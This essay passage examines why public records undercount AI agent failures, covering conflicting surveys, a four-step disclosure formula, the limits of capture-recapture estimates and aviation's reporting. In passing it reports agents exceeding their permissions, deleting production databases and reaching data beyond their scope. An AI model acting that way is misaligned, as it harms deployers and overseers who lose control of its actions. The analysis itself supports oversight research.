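Economist Enterprise and McKinsey did their surveys in the same two months and got 98% and 8%. Part of the gap is due to sampling, since every firm in the Economist Enterprise survey was large and already ran agents. But differences between the samples can't plausibly explain a twelvefold gap, so neither number, nor their average, is a reliable estimate of how common agent incidents are.

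The surveys also group very different events under one label. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a procurement agent that should only suggest vendors but emails a supplier to ask for a quote. This is a scope violation, but so is deleting a customer database, and a company would answer yes to the survey question in either case.

Zenity's chief executive called scope violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which is more than the company's survey supports. In the survey, 53% of respondents said that agents had exceeded their permissions, and 8% said this never happened. The remaining 39% presumably didn't know or gave some answer in between, but he counted them all as having had violations.

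The loss figures are no more reliable. According to the announcement of the Token Security survey, 35% reported financial losses, but it doesn't specify whether this means 35% of all respondents or 35% of those who had an incident. It is probably the latter, which would mean that about 23% of all the organisations lost money. The announcement gives no amounts. It also states that no respondent reported zero material impact, which is odd because near misses were more common in EMA's survey than incidents with a measurable effect.

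An organisation's report that it knows of no out-of-scope agent action is also weak evidence that none occurred. According to TechInformed, just over a third of EMA's respondents reported "no known" out-of-scope action and 1% were unsure, but 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Some of the organisations that reported no known action probably could not tell whether one had occurred.

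None of these surveys gives a failure rate. They count organisations, so a firm with one stray email counts the same as a firm with fifty deletions. They also do not divide the number of incidents by the number of tasks that agents completed.

EMA's survey results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most failures companies know about become public. In the survey, 29% of 202 firms, or about 59, said an agent's action had a measurable impact on them. The Agent Incident Registry lists 38 failures of generative agents without an attacker, worldwide over more than four years. The two numbers count different things, and EMA's respondents may have included attacks. But even if two-thirds of those 59 firms were exaggerating or had misunderstood the question, the other 20 or so would come from a sample of only 202 firms, and thousands of other large firms use agents.

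Outsiders also seem to find few such failures. Only seven of EMA's 202 respondents said they most often first learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. Most firms that notice the problem can therefore decide whether anyone else hears about it.

### The four steps as a formula

Multiplying the number of failures by the chance of passing each of the four steps gives the expected number of public cases:

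**public cases = failures × chance of being noticed × chance of being traced × chance of being told to outsiders × chance of being taken up**

Each chance applies only to failures that passed the previous step. For instance, the chance of tracing is the share of noticed failures that somebody connects to the AI system.

As an invented example, suppose customer-facing bots and internal agents each fail 1,000 times and differ only in how often somebody tells outsiders about the failures.

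| | Customer-facing bots | Internal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed (chance 0.6) | 600 | 600 |
| Traced to the AI system (chance 0.7) | 420 | 420 |
| Told to outsiders (chance 0.4 for bots, 0.05 for internal agents) | 168 | 21 |
| Taken up (chance 0.5) | 84 | 10.5 |

Both groups failed equally often, but a bot's failure was eight times as likely to become public (0.4 versus 0.05). On average, the bots therefore produce 84 public cases and the internal agents 10.5, and anyone who had only those cases would think the bots failed eight times as often.

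Dividing the number of public cases by the four chances would recover the 1,000 failures, but nobody knows the chances, and an error of a few percentage points in a small one changes the estimate a lot. If outsiders actually hear of 5% of traced internal failures, an analyst who guessed 10% would estimate 500 failures, and one who guessed 2% would estimate 2,500. Failures of internal agents are the least visible to the public, which also makes their number the hardest to estimate.

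The same arithmetic applies to changes over time. If employees become twice as willing to talk after a famous case, the number of public cases doubles even though the agents fail no more often than before.

The formula also helps explain what private data can add. Respondents to an anonymous survey don't have to tell the public or interest a journalist, but they can report only failures that their organisation noticed and traced to an agent. In a session log, the agent's role is already clear, so a researcher depends mainly on the developer noticing the failure. Hidden tests like those Zeng and colleagues used can find failures that nobody noticed, but so far researchers have run them on set tasks rather than on a company's daily work.

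### Why overlapping lists do not reveal the total

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of a population they cannot see in full. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they might catch 100, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 they catch have a mark, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake has about 500 fish. The estimate is N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish caught both times.

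Two incident lists can't be treated as two catches of fish in a capture-recapture estimate, because they violate two of the method's assumptions. The method assumes that appearing in the first catch doesn't change a fish's chance of appearing in the second, and that every fish has a similar chance of being caught.

The lists copy from one another or from the same newspapers, so the overlap is too large and the estimate is too small. If the second biologist had mostly caught fish that the first one pointed out, and 80 of the 100 had marks, the formula would give 125 fish instead of 500.

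Lists compiled from completely different places cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If exactly one failure appeared both among the 547 GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed and among the registry's 38 cases, the formula would give more than 20,000 failures. If two appeared in both, the estimate would halve. An estimate that unstable is worthless, and the small overlap would mostly reflect that one group searched GitHub and the other searched 17 kinds of source, mostly different from GitHub.

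Statisticians can correct for some of this copying if they have three or more lists, but not for failures that have almost no chance of getting onto any list. If a company restores a backup and its three engineers never mention the failure, it appears on no list and adds nothing to the overlaps the method relies on. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own data, writing that duplicate reports cannot reveal how many events nobody disclosed or found.

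### Aviation's reports give lessons, not a rate

Better reporting would not by itself solve this problem. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme for pilots, is about as good a model as exists. Its staff combine reports of the same event, so it counts each event only once. Yet Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says the reports cannot be used to estimate how often such events happen in total, or to establish a stable trend.

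Because people choose whether to report, we can conclude only that at least as many events took place as were reported. If an airline starts encouraging its crews to file reports, the number goes up without any change in how they fly.

The reports are still valuable, because an investigator can learn from one event without knowing how common it is. Ezell and colleagues describe a scheme used in aviation to sort the causes of an incident into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, the supervision, and the organisation behind it. An investigator could analyse the PocketOS deletion in a similar way. The agent's command was the act, and the conditions included a powerful token in an unrelated file and a hosting service that did not require confirmation. Those conditions are worth fixing however often such deletions happen.

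Aviation has reliable accident rates because crashes are hard to hide, the law requires investigations, and someone counts the flights. Outsiders have no count of AI agent sessions, and many agent failures leave no evidence as visible as a wreck.

A legal duty to report would help only with the failures it covers. Kumar and colleagues mention a public database of data breaches whose maintainers warn that disclosure laws skew its contents. Measuring the actual failure rate would require a random sample of sessions, including those in which nobody complained, and only vendors and deployers have the logs. Tang and colleagues suggest running their method continuously on live sessions, which would let a company calculate how often its staff objected to a failure. The public would still depend on the company to release the result.

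### Do serious failures come out anyway?

A sceptic could accept all of this but argue that the failures that stay hidden are trivial, because those that do real harm have victims, witnesses and lawyers, and so become public eventually.

There is good evidence for part of this. In nine in ten episodes in the session study, the only harm was lost effort and trust. More of EMA's respondents reported a near miss than a measurable impact. PocketOS's data loss affected people at rental counters within a day, and when Amazon's shop broke down in March 2026, every customer who tried to check out could tell. The more people a failure hurts, the more of them can complain, and the harder it becomes for a company to settle with them all.

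Even if serious failures are more likely to become public, some may stay hidden. Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 of 1,000 failures are serious, and that half of the serious ones become public but only 1% of the other 900 do. The public would hear of 50 serious failures and nine minor ones, and might conclude that serious failures get publicised, even though another 50 remained hidden.

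The known cases also suggest that chance plays a large part in which failures become public. The deletion by Amazon's Kiro and Meta's Sev 1 incident became public only through leaks, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a search it began after the Hugging Face attack. Without the leaks or that attack, some of these failures could easily have stayed private.

Every failure anyone can name has surfaced, so the known cases cannot show that serious failures always do. The delays are more informative. On 1 September 2026, the Medicare breach was more than two months old and OpenAI had already documented it, but nobody outside OpenAI could have listed it among known failures. A public list made that day would have been missing a serious case, and there is no reason to think today's list is complete.

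The sceptic's best answer is that these cases were not very serious. Kiro's deletion interrupted a billing tool in one region. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records. None of these failures killed anyone or ruined a business. The sceptic is probably right that harm on that scale would be hard to keep secret, although the AI system's part in it might stay hidden.

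Many failures, however, fall between a wasted afternoon and a disaster and still matter to the people affected. A company can lose a large sum, expose customers' data to the wrong employees or misinform thousands of people without outsiders being able to see it. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project before anyone noticed, even inside the company. The sceptic's argument works for harm that is sudden, visible and felt by outsiders, but it is weak for harm that is slow, invisible or confined to one organisation, even when that harm is large.

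Trivial failures are relevant to serious ones. An agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a test file may later ignore the same instruction when it has access to a live database. A company that hears only about disasters has fewer chances to discover such a problem before it does serious damage.

### What is probably missing

The table lists the kinds of failure the public record most likely under-represents. Each row is an inference from the evidence in the last column, not something anyone has counted.

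| Kind of failure | Step where it probably stops | Grounds for the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, and deletions that a backup reversed | Telling outsiders | 36% of EMA's respondents reported near misses, and a company gains little by announcing one |
| Internal failures at small and medium-sized firms | Telling outsiders | The known leaks come from very large companies, where sources can stay anonymous |
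| Damage that the logs attribute to an employee | Tracing | Many agents work through employees' logins, and fewer than half of ISACA's respondents had high confidence that they could investigate an incident |
| Access to data that nobody misused or noticed | Noticing, or telling outsiders | Meta's incident needed a leak, and the Medicare breach a later search |
| Wrong answers about one customer's account | Noticing, or telling outsiders | Other customers cannot check them, and a refund usually ends the matter |
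| Money that an agent wastes slowly | Noticing | One developer discovered an oversized cloud database only after six months |
| Plausible but wrong work in fields such as law or long-term planning | Noticing | Errors there take an expert or a long time to find |
| Failures that people report only in languages other than English | Being taken up | Kumar and colleagues searched in English |

The evidence that some failures never became public is strongest for near misses. Companies admit to them in anonymous surveys, but hardly any appear in the public collections, whose rules often exclude them.

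There is less direct evidence about unnoticed errors in professional work. Reid and colleagues observe that software is unusual because programs can check the results and errors show up quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it, and a long-term plan has no correct answer to compare it with. They add that agents currently struggle most in fields without such quick checks. If they are right, agents fail more often in the work where people are slowest to notice. But a law firm that has not spotted its agent's errors cannot report them in a survey, and the session study covers only programming. To find out how common these errors are, experts would have to check a sample of finished work that looked fine.
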